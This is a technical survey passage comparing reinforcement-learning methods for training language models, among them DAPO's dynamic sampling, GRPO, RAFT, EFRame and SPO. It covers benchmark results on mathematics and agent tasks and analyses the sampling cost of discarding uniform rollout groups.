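The DAPO team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Each round of sampling produced 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems, 8,192 in total, and an answer could be up to 20,480 tokens long. The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, averaged over 32 repetitions.

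| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in a group | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain of any single change, eight points, which is between two and three of the competition's 30 problems. But each row includes all the changes above it, so the table doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO. For example, if Clip-Higher keeps the answers within a group more varied, more of the tasks drawn will give mixed groups.

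The paper mainly compares DAPO with DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained from the same base model and which scored 47. DAPO beat that score with half as many training steps. But each step is a gradient update, and dynamic sampling makes each update use more rollouts. If half of the sampled groups were uniform, each update would need twice as many rollouts, so halving the number of updates would save no sampling.

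The DAPO team gives two reasons why dynamic sampling need not make training take longer. First, the trainer has to wait for every answer in a round of sampling to finish, so a few very long answers usually determine how long the round takes. Extra rollouts can run alongside these and add little time. Second, training needs fewer updates when the batches are better. In a separate test on a baseline setup, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner than the run without it.

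The argument about long answers holds only if the extra rollouts start at the same time as the others. In the published algorithm, the trainer draws more tasks only after it has scored the previous batch, so each extra round adds another wait for the longest answer. A trainer could avoid this by starting with more tasks than it expects to need. The argument about fewer updates doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how much each update improves the model, which can vary with the model and tasks.

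Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no such improvement. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of eight responses on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also made each step take over 25% longer.

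Lian's explanation, that dynamic sampling removes good answers and leaves the policy to learn from inferior ones, doesn't match the published algorithm. Lian describes a rule that draws more answers to the same question until some are right and some are wrong, and gives an example in which the rule removes all the correct answers from a group. DAPO keeps all the correct answers in a mixed group. When every answer is correct, it discards the whole group, so no inferior answers are left to reinforce. If Lian's code followed Lian's description, the experiment tested a different method. If the code followed DAPO, the result stands but needs another explanation.

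Lian also reports that DAPO without dynamic sampling did best overall on four general benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 53.3%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% for the untrained model. The benchmark table has no row for DAPO with dynamic sampling, so the evidence against dynamic sampling comes only from the Countdown runs. Still, those runs suggest that the eight-point gain on AIME may not carry over to a much smaller model and a narrower task.

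### A search agent that gained from the filter

The effect on agents varies even more. *DSPO* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by querying a search engine over several turns. A rollout earned 1 if its final answer contained the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The trainer drew one question at a time, sampled a group of rollouts, kept the group if it included both successes and failures, and continued until the batch was full.

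DSPO combines this filter with *sequence-level clipping*, which replaces each token's importance ratio with the geometric mean of the ratios across the response. This reduces the influence of a few tokens with extreme ratios on the update. Gu and colleagues tested the filter and the clipping separately and averaged accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
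| Plain GRPO | 37.7% |
| Sequence-level clipping, no filter | 31.3% |
| Filter, token-level clipping (DAPO) | 40.6% |
| Filter and sequence-level clipping (DSPO) | 53.1% |

The filter added almost 22 points with sequence-level clipping. With token-level clipping, DAPO scored only about three points higher than plain GRPO, and both runs collapsed early in training. The unfiltered run with sequence-level clipping was stable but stopped improving at a low reward. So the filter seems to have been useful mainly when something else kept training stable.

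The 22-point gap is still surprisingly large. Uniform groups have zero advantage whether or not the trainer discards them, so filtering them out mostly has the effect of a larger batch. The filtered run also used more rollouts per update, so the comparison is less even than it looks. On mathematics, the complete DSPO method beat GRPO by less than three points on each of two benchmarks (79.8% against 77.2%, and 75.5% against 72.8%).

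### Household and shopping agents that lost the format signal

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, found nearly the opposite pattern when they added dynamic sampling to GRPO and to GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues developed for agents. In addition to comparing whole rollouts, GiGPO compares what different rollouts did next from the same situation. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on examples of successful runs before reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' success rates.

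| Method | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| GRPO with filter | 49.6% | 46.2% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| GiGPO | 81.1% | 56.6% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| GiGPO with filter | 60.6% | 76.8% | 60.3% | 82.4% |
| SAMPO | 92.7% | 77.7% | 97.7% | 84.0% |

On mathematics problems where the model could run Python code, the same filter raised GRPO's score from 50.0 to 54.7 on AIME 2024 and from 30.8 to 39.0 on AIME 2025. On ALFWorld it lowered GRPO's success rate by about 13 points at both model sizes.

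Wang and colleagues trace the loss to the format of the agent's commands. The agent must put its reasoning and command inside particular tags, and a rollout that doesn't loses 0.1 points. Early in training, every rollout in many groups fails because of format errors. Without the filter, the policy quickly learns the correct format from these groups because differences in the penalty give them nonzero advantages, as with the penalty for invalid commands in Feng and colleagues' runs. The filter discards these groups because it checks only whether the agent completed the task.

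They argue that GiGPO is less vulnerable because its step-by-step comparisons provide other signals, and they conclude that the filter works well with GiGPO. The agent's format did stay more stable with GiGPO and the filter than with GRPO and the filter. The WebShop results also support the conclusion, especially the 20-point gain for the smaller model. But on ALFWorld, GiGPO scored about 20 points lower with the filter at both model sizes, an even larger drop than GRPO's. If GiGPO protects the agent from losing the format, then losing the format can't explain this drop.

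Another possible cause is the limit on resampling. DAPO's algorithm keeps drawing tasks until the buffer is full, but the ARLArena trainer stopped after a set number of tries. Raising this limit from two to three increased DAPO's success rate on ALFWorld by 22 points. If each try draws a full batch of 16 groups, two tries fill the buffer only when at least half the groups are mixed, while three tries fill it when at least a third are. A trainer that often reaches the limit may update on too few groups, which dynamic sampling is supposed to prevent.

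Wang and colleagues' method, SAMPO, combines the filter with GiGPO's advantages and sequence-level clipping. It had the best results in all four columns, though another of their tables gives 74.1% for the smaller model on WebShop, which would put it behind GiGPO with the filter. They don't report SAMPO without the filter, so its results aren't evidence that the filter helps. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, sequence-level clipping alone reached 78.6% and GiGPO alone reached 81.1%, so these two parts could account for most of the gain.

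A trainer could keep the training signal about format by filtering on total reward instead of success. The batch would then include groups in which every rollout failed but the format penalties differed. But these groups could leave less room in the batch for groups that contain a success.

### Keeping only the groups with the most varied rewards

Some training methods filter out groups without sampling replacements. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 rollouts from each of eight starting situations and ranked the groups by the standard deviation of their rewards. Their method, StarPO-S, trains by default on the top quarter, which here is two groups.

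Ranking is useful when rewards have many possible values. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, each move subtracts 0.1 points from the reward. Two failed attempts of different lengths therefore have different rewards, so a rule that discards only groups whose rewards are all identical would discard very few.

The RAGEN team designed StarPO-S to stop training from collapsing. In their first runs, agents often repeated the same reasoning in every attempt, a failure the team calls the "Echo Trap". A drop in reward variation could be an early sign of it. In a PPO run on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid and slips sideways on two-thirds of its moves, the variation dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

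In these PPO runs on FrozenLake, training stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100 when the trainer filtered out 25% of the groups, and it didn't collapse when the trainer filtered out 50%. The benefit was modest with GRPO. The models in these experiments had only half a billion parameters, so larger agents may respond differently.

Filtering also reduced the number of updates per round. A full round of 128 rollouts provided four updates of 32 rollouts each, but keeping only a quarter of them leaves enough for one. Fewer updates shorten training and keep the data closer to on-policy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that agents learned faster when the trainer collected fresh rollouts more often. Some of the improved stability may therefore come from making fewer updates on each set of rollouts rather than from choosing the right groups.

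A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (2026), examines when this kind of filtering works. It proves that the part of the gradient that comes from the task can be no larger than the square root of the reward variance. For rewards of 0 and 1, this limit is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.1 at a pass rate of 0.01. Groups with little variation in reward therefore contribute little to learning even when they are not exactly uniform, while other parts of the update, such as the KL penalty, still act at full strength.

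Ranking works best when some groups have a high reward variance and others have almost none. If the variances are all similar, the filter discards groups more or less at random, and a fixed quota forces it to do this even when every group is useful. Randomness in the environment also matters, because an agent that does the same thing twice can succeed once and fail once by luck. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, the filter had a clear advantage when the environment was up to 50% random, but none at 80% to 100%. Discarding whole groups also worked better than discarding individual trajectories.

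### Giving hard tasks more weight

None of these filters increases the number of hard groups that contain a success. But a trainer can give more weight to the few that do by scaling up their advantages.

GRPO already somewhat increases the relative weight of groups with few successes when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with four successes, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8.0. With one success, they add up to 5.3, or 66% as much. Without the division, the totals would be 4.0 and 1.75, so the group with one success would have only 44% as much weight.

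Going further can make training very noisy. To give both kinds of task the same total weight in the pool with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the trainer would have to multiply the advantages in hard groups by about 18. A single success in a group of eight would then have an advantage of almost 48 instead of 2.65. The multiplier would also apply to any wrong answer that the checker accepted by mistake, which is a greater danger on hard tasks because genuine successes are rare. It has no effect on groups in which every attempt fails.

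### Learning from uniform groups

Several methods give uniform groups a nonzero advantage instead of discarding them. NGRPO (Negative-enhanced Group Relative Policy Optimization) does this for all-fail groups by adding an imaginary success when it computes the mean and standard deviation. With eight failures and one imaginary success, the mean reward is 1/9 and each failure gets an advantage of about −0.35, so the update makes all eight attempts less probable.

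This could help when all the rollouts repeat one mistake, for example if an ALFWorld agent keeps checking its inventory. But the update contains no information about what the agent should do instead. It also penalizes the useful steps in each failed attempt, including any the agent needs to succeed.

Other methods vary the training signal within a uniform group. RL-ZVP, from *No Prompt Left Behind* (2026), gives a token a higher advantage when the policy was less certain at that point, as measured by its entropy. LENS works on whole answers and penalizes a wrong answer more heavily when the policy was more confident in it. Neither method needs a stronger model to provide solutions.

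So far, the measured gains are inconsistent. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tests RL-ZVP on top of a GRPO setup that already stored prompts for reuse, with models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Average scores on text, image and video benchmarks rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) tests the idea more directly by training only on groups whose advantages would otherwise be zero. Its method uses the estimated probability that each token is correct as the advantage. This beat RL-ZVP by an average of 3.2%, which suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit. However, these groups include problems the model always solved as well as problems it never solved, so the gain may not come from learning from failures.

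## Rejection sampling and RAFT

DAPO discards uniform groups but still learns from the failures in mixed ones. *Rejection sampling* drops those failures too. The trainer samples many rollouts, keeps the best or the correct ones, and trains the policy to imitate them. The best-known version for language models is RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which Dong, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2023.

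### Ranking answers by preference

Dong and colleagues designed RAFT to make a model's replies match human preferences, so their tasks had no right or wrong answers. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which replies people would prefer, and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
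3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, then start the next round.

Fine-tuning here is ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of every token in a kept response. It uses no advantage estimates, and rejected responses don't affect the weights.

The team tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies. With K = 32, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. Human graders compared replies to 100 prompts and preferred RAFT's on 66 and PPO's on 14, with 20 ties. The result was closer, at 44 to 32, against a PPO run with a weaker KL penalty.

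RAFT also needs less memory than PPO because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps, so the trainer can load one model at a time. PPO typically needs four at once: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards. Separating the steps also lets one model learn from another's samples. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, reached a reward of 0.74 by imitating LLaMA's best responses, compared with 0.21 by imitating its own.

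A person can also read the kept responses before the model is trained on them. In an early run, the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to emoji and hash signs, and the policy began using them throughout its replies. Dong and colleagues fixed this by cleaning or deleting the affected samples.

Larger values of K gave better results, but with diminishing returns. With a slightly lower sampling temperature, the final reward was 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for K = 16 and 2.33 for K = 32. Dong and colleagues show that the expected reward of the best of K responses exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to

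$$\sqrt{\log K}$$

If the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward of the best of K rollouts is pass@K. When the pass rate is low, pass@K at first grows almost in proportion to K, as does the chance of a mixed group. The returns diminish only once at least one success among the K rollouts has become fairly likely.

### Keeping only correct answers

For mathematics and other tasks with verifiable answers, a checker can replace the reward model. The trainer then usually keeps every correct rollout instead of one per prompt. This method is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

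The two selection rules differ most when every rollout fails. Ranking still returns a top-scoring response, even if several are tied. This is reasonable for preferences, since the best of eight mediocre replies may still be better than the model's usual one. But on a mathematics problem, ranking would train the model to imitate a wrong answer. A correctness filter rejects every response, so the policy learns nothing from that task, as with an all-fail group in GRPO.

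Partial scores make the choice less clear. If the best rollout for a WebShop task buys a shirt in the wrong colour, ranking keeps that rollout. The agent may learn useful searching and clicking from it, but it also learns to buy the wrong colour.

With a correctness filter, the trainer needs 1/p rollouts on average to get one success.

| Pass rate (p) | Rollouts per success, on average | Chance of any success in four rollouts |
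|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Keeping all the correct rollouts also favours easy tasks. With the same number of attempts, a task with a pass rate of 0.5 contributes ten times as many training examples as one with a pass rate of 0.05.

A trainer could remove this imbalance by sampling each task until it finds one correct answer and training on that answer alone. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this procedure maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, because

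$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \big|\ y\ \text{is correct}\big]$$

where x is the task and y is an answer. On a logarithmic scale, raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. The paper doubts that there is a rigorous reason to prefer this scale. It is also expensive, since a task with a pass rate of 0.001 needs 1,000 rollouts for one training example. If the trainer instead stops after a fixed number of attempts and skips the tasks with no success, the hardest tasks again get too little weight. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) varies the number of samples from task to task.

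### RAFT++ and its plateau

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a trainer loses by ignoring failures. They trained two models on mathematics, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. They also added GRPO's importance ratio and clipping to RAFT. They call the result RAFT++, and it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min(\rho_{i,t},\ 1+\varepsilon)$$

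Here N is the number of sampled answers, L is an answer's length in tokens and ρ is each token's importance ratio. The factor k is 1 for an answer with the highest reward in its group and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this definition would also keep all four answers when all are wrong, since they tie for the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues describe the kept answers as positive samples, so they presumably exclude these groups.

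Every kept answer has a positive weight, so only the upper clipping limit, 1 + ε, has an effect. This limit is needed, because adding the importance ratio without clipping made RAFT perform worse.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. *Reinforce* is a basic policy gradient method that here gives every correct answer a weight of +1 and every wrong answer a weight of −1, without comparing answers within a group. *Reinforce-Rej* is the same method, except that the trainer first removes all uniform groups.

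| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one, although it trained only on correct answers. It improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed noticeably around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it.

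Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models. Once entropy was low, the policy rarely produced a different line of reasoning, so it had few new successes to learn from. When they added Clip-Higher on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ reached a higher training reward late in the run.

Part of the loss of variety may come from tasks the model has already mastered. Suppose a policy always solves a problem, half the time by algebra and half the time by a diagram. In a group of four answers, the split is uneven 62.5% of the time. If three answers use algebra, RAFT makes algebra more likely, although both methods work equally well. The next group is then more likely to lean the same way, and over many rounds one method can disappear by chance. GRPO makes no update in this case because all four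 answers receive the same reward.

The original RAFT experiments showed no similar loss. With K at 32 and a temperature of 1, the model's vocabulary was slightly more varied after training than before. But those runs converged within about a dozen rounds, and the measures counted distinct words and phrases across all the replies, so a model can score well while giving nearly the same answer every time it sees a particular problem.

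### Why removing all-wrong groups helped

Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one step at a time on the Llama model to find out what makes GRPO better than plain Reinforce. Training reward rose most when they removed the problems on which every answer was wrong. Removing only those on which every answer was right had little effect. Removing both kept entropy steadier and raised the reward slightly further. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it ignores problems with only wrong answers.

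Failures can still be useful. In plain Reinforce, each answer in an all-wrong group gets a weight of −1, so the update makes every answer in the group less likely, with no correct answer to make more likely. At a pass rate of 0.05, 81% of groups of four are all wrong. Removing these groups fixes a problem in Reinforce that GRPO doesn't have, because GRPO already gives their answers zero advantage. The improved versions of Reinforce also still learn from the wrong answers in mixed groups. RAFT++, the method that reached a plateau, drops every failure.

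The result of another variant is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If ignoring all-wrong groups fully explained the improvement, subtracting the group's average reward should also have helped, because it gives those groups zero advantage. But this variant did not improve the reward, and it made the model drift further from its starting point.

### How failures keep attempts varied

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on feedback from its correct answers and another only on feedback from its wrong ones. They used 7,500 mathematics problems and eight rollouts per problem.

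Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on successes improved single-attempt accuracy but quickly reduced entropy. Given more than eight attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training only on failures also improved single-attempt accuracy but kept entropy close to its original level, and with 256 attempts the model did about as well as the untrained one or better. Entropy under GRPO and PPO was between these two levels.

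The difference appears in how each update changes a single token choice. Before choosing a token, the model assigns every candidate a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the policy has three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and samples the first. Zhu and colleagues' formulas give these logit changes, up to a common factor.

| Candidate's probability | After a success | After a failure |
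|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (sampled) | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

Training on a success lowers the probability of the most likely alternative most, even if that alternative would also have worked. Training on a failure raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the gain goes to behaviours that were already likely. This helps the policy keep trying several approaches when it has good alternatives, but it does little for a behaviour the policy almost never tries. A candidate with a probability of 0.0001 would gain only 0.00006 on the same scale.

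Shi and colleagues consider this effect dangerous when failures dominate, because it can raise entropy too far. However, Zhu and colleagues' formulas imply that the probability doesn't spread evenly over the whole vocabulary.

Later experiments support the effect on entropy more strongly than they support training on failures alone. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that successes reduce entropy and failures maintain it, but it found that training on only one of them damages reasoning. With a Qwen mathematics model, training only on failures merely matched DAPO when the model had 32 attempts, and the paper concludes that the earlier result holds only for certain models. *EAPO* (2026) found the same entropy pattern outside mathematics, in an 8-billion-parameter model that answered open-ended questions.

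RAFT is an extreme case of a general tendency to lose entropy during training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show that many policy gradient methods reduce entropy, and that even numerical precision affects how fast it falls. But raising entropy isn't enough by itself. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), two methods that encourage variety raised entropy substantially but did not produce the best reasoning.

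Some groups of failures are also more informative than others. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training works better when the wrong answers in a group differ from one another. According to a language model that judged the reasoning, identical wrong answers mostly came from the same basic error, while different wrong answers came from different errors. Eight copies of one mistake therefore provide little more information than a single copy, whereas eight different mistakes show that the policy is still searching. RAFT makes no use of this difference because it discards both groups.

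### RAFT on household, shopping and science tasks

RAFT's success on mathematics does not reliably carry over to agents. Shi and colleagues trained four models with RAFT and GRPO, using eight rollouts per task and no prior training on example runs. The table gives average rewards, which equal success rates for ALFWorld.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
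| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | RAFT | 0.826 | 0.450 | 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RAFT | 0.914 | 0.682 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GRPO | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | RAFT | 0.886 | 0.659 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | GRPO | 0.912 | 0.695 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | RAFT | 0.064 | 0.434 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | GRPO | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.076 |

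Shi and colleagues attribute RAFT's lower scores with the smallest model to a shortage of successful samples. This explanation fits the results on WebShop and ScienceWorld, where RAFT scored far below GRPO. But on ALFWorld, RAFT beat GRPO by more than ten points with the same model. A shortage of successes should also hurt GRPO, whose ALFWorld score dropped more than RAFT's between the 7-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models. RAFT never directly lowers the probability of any behaviour, which may have protected it from the kind of instability that Shi and colleagues saw in their GRPO run.

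RAFT's clearest weakness with the two Qwen2.5 models is on ScienceWorld. Unfinished runs can earn partial scores there, so keeping the highest-scoring rollout can teach the agent to imitate an unfinished experiment. The test was also unusually hard because it had 13 kinds of experiment that were not among the 17 used in training. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* reports that failures help a model generalize, so a method that ignores them might do especially badly on unfamiliar experiments. With the newer Qwen3 model, however, RAFT came within two points of GRPO. A stronger model probably produces more good runs to imitate, which makes the choice of method less important.

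Results on mathematics can be a poor guide to results on agent tasks. With the Llama model, RAFT scored close to GRPO on grade-school mathematics (0.620 against 0.664) but far below it on ALFWorld (0.064 against 0.521). Shi and colleagues note that training is more volatile with this model than with the Qwen models, and the ranking of the other methods also changed between benchmarks. RAFT's low ALFWorld score could mean that the policy found too few early successes to start learning, or that it learned something and then lost it.

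### Extra attempts on the hardest problems

A trainer can combine the two approaches by training the model on failures from ordinary tasks but only on successes from hard ones. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that included images, such as geometry diagrams.

EFRame samples five answers per problem. If some are correct and some are wrong, it trains on all five, as GRPO does. If all five are wrong, it samples 20 more at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 and keeps only the correct ones, discarding over 95% of these extra samples.

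If the higher temperature left the pass rate unchanged, a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 would have a 23% chance of at least one success in the first five attempts and a 72% chance in all 25. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance would rise from 5% to 22%. Problems with a pass rate of 0.5 would rarely need the second round, so most of the extra sampling goes to the hard problems.

When only one of the 20 extra answers is correct, its advantage is about +4.36 and each of the 19 failures has an advantage of about −0.23. These advantages sum to zero, but EFRame drops the failures, so the whole update pushes toward the correct answer. This is close to RAFT, except that a rarer success gets a larger weight.

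EFRame also stores answers with large advantages in a *replay buffer* and trains on them again every five steps. Clipping limits how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens in a rare correct answer, and replay allows several such updates. The stored answers become increasingly off-policy as the model changes.

On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the untrained model scored 38.4%. GRPO raised this to 50.8%, DAPO to 49.1% and EFRame to 55.2%. Each EFRame step took 442 seconds, 1.35 times as long as a GRPO step with five answers per problem. Raising GRPO to 20 answers per problem made each step take about four times as long. EFRame's lead was much smaller on four broader benchmarks of visual mathematics, averaging 55.1%, against 54.2% for GRPO and 54.5% for DAPO.

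Wang and colleagues then removed EFRame's parts one at a time on the geometry problems. Without the extra attempts, the training reward levelled off early. When they kept the failed extra attempts, the model improved quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test problems. Without replay, EFRame did worse than plain GRPO, and entropy rose out of control. Training on a rare success only once disrupted the model's existing behavior without establishing a better one.

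## What the discarded attempts cost

EFRame and DAPO discard rollouts only after generating them, so discarding them doesn't save that computation. How much overhead the discarded rollouts add depends on the rule for replacing them and on whether methods are compared by updates, rollouts, tokens or hours.

### Two prices for a usable group

Suppose a trainer stays with one task until it has at least one success and one failure. If the first rollout succeeds, the trainer needs 1/(1 − p) more on average to see a failure. If the first rollout fails, it needs 1/p more to see a success. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, count the first rollout and weight each of these waits by its probability:

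$$\mathbb{E}[N]=1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

This comes to three rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 and 100 at a pass rate of 0.01.

Xu and Ding present the formula as the cost of dynamic sampling, but DAPO moves on to another task after a uniform group, so its cost depends on the whole pool. If m̄ is the probability of a mixed group, averaged over the tasks in the pool, the trainer samples 1/m̄ groups for each one it keeps:

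$$\text{rollouts per mixed group}=\frac{G}{\bar m}$$

The table compares the two costs when every task in the pool has the same pass rate.

| Pass rate (p) | Staying with one task | Filtering groups of 8 | Filtering groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 104 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 1,008 |

On hard tasks all three columns are close to 1/p, because each rule requires at least one success and the rest of the group adds little to the total. At a pass rate of 0.5, staying takes fewer rollouts because the trainer can stop after about three, although it then has fewer to compare. Both rollout counts rise again on tasks that the model almost always solves, because the trainer then has to keep sampling until the model fails, so a pass rate of 0.99 requires as many rollouts as one of 0.01.

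When tasks have different pass rates, the two methods need different numbers of rollouts. In the earlier example, where half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.5 and half 0.01, staying with each task takes about 52 rollouts on average, while filtering groups of eight takes 15 per mixed group. Filtering needs fewer because nearly all the groups it keeps come from the easier half, whereas staying gives both halves equal shares of the batch.

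Filtering would require fewer rollouts at the shares of mixed groups measured in real agent runs. For the agents that converse with users, 61% and 69% of groups were mixed, so a usable group of eight would take about 13 and 12 rollouts, respectively. For the software agents in *SWE-growth*, a usable group of eight would take 14.5 rollouts, and a usable group of four would take 8.1.

Xu and Ding saw far more waste on mathematics. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, sampling eight rollouts for each competition problem. During training, the share of rollouts in uniform groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. At 80%, filtering requires generating 40 rollouts on average for every eight the trainer uses. The rise suggests that many of these groups were uniform because the model had mastered the problems.

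### One rollout per task

Xu and Ding's own method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), does away with groups. It samples one rollout per task and compares the result with a running estimate of that task's pass rate, v̂:

$$A=r-\hat v$$

SPO's estimate for each task starts from eight rollouts sampled before training. Each new result updates the estimate, while older results lose weight, and they lose it faster when the policy has changed more. The estimate effectively draws on 8 to 25 results. SPO then scales the advantages across the whole batch, so no task needs its own group of rollouts with both successes and failures.

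It also draws tasks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$$

A task with an estimated pass rate of 0.01 therefore comes up about 27% as often as one at 0.5.

On five mathematics competitions, the majority answer among 32 attempts was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single attempt was almost the same, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO.

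Xu and Ding contrast SPO's one rollout per task with the ten needed when a trainer stays with a task whose pass rate is 0.1. But that one rollout usually fails. At a pass rate of 0.01, a failure has an advantage of only −0.01 before scaling, and the trainer still needs 100 rollouts on average for each success. SPO's memory is too short to distinguish a pass rate of 0.01 from zero. After a long run of failures, the estimate falls toward zero, and the sampler draws the task only about 9% as often as a task with an estimate of 0.5. SPO saves the most rollouts on tasks the model has mastered, where it can sample less and doesn't have to wait for a failure.

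### The unit decides the verdict

If half the groups in a DAPO run are uniform, the run must generate twice as many rollouts as its updates use. How large this overhead looks depends on the unit used to measure it.

| Unit | Effect of the discarded rollouts on each update |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps | None |
| Rollouts | Twice as many |
| Generated tokens | More than twice as many if the discarded rollouts are long, fewer if they are short |
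| Tool calls | The same as for tokens, but the price per call can vary |
| GPU-hours | Depends on how much of the time goes into sampling |
| Elapsed time | Depends on how much hardware would otherwise sit idle |

Counting rollouts understates the resources an all-fail group uses when failures run long. On ALFWorld, eight failures that use all 50 turns take 400 turns, whereas eight successes like the ten-turn egg run take 80. Tool calls matter most when they are slow or carry a fee, as with a paid search service, and token counts can leave out that time or money entirely.

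For GPU-hours, the important figure is the split between sampling and updating. Shi and colleagues timed both for GRPO on 16 GPUs.

| Model and task | Sampling per step | Updating per step | Share spent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 406 s | 88 s | 82% |
| 4 billion, ALFWorld | 714 s | 189 s | 79% |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 343 s | 55 s | 86% |
| 4 billion, mathematics | 1,148 s | 121 s | 90% |

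If sampling time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts, doubling the rollouts on ALFWorld would lengthen the smaller model's step from 494 to 900 seconds. Dynamic sampling would then need 45% fewer updates to reach the same success rate in the same time. This estimate is rough because Shi and colleagues' system can overlap the two stages. ALFWorld responds almost instantly, so an agent that waits for software tests would probably spend a larger share of its time sampling.

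### When waiting hides the extra rollouts

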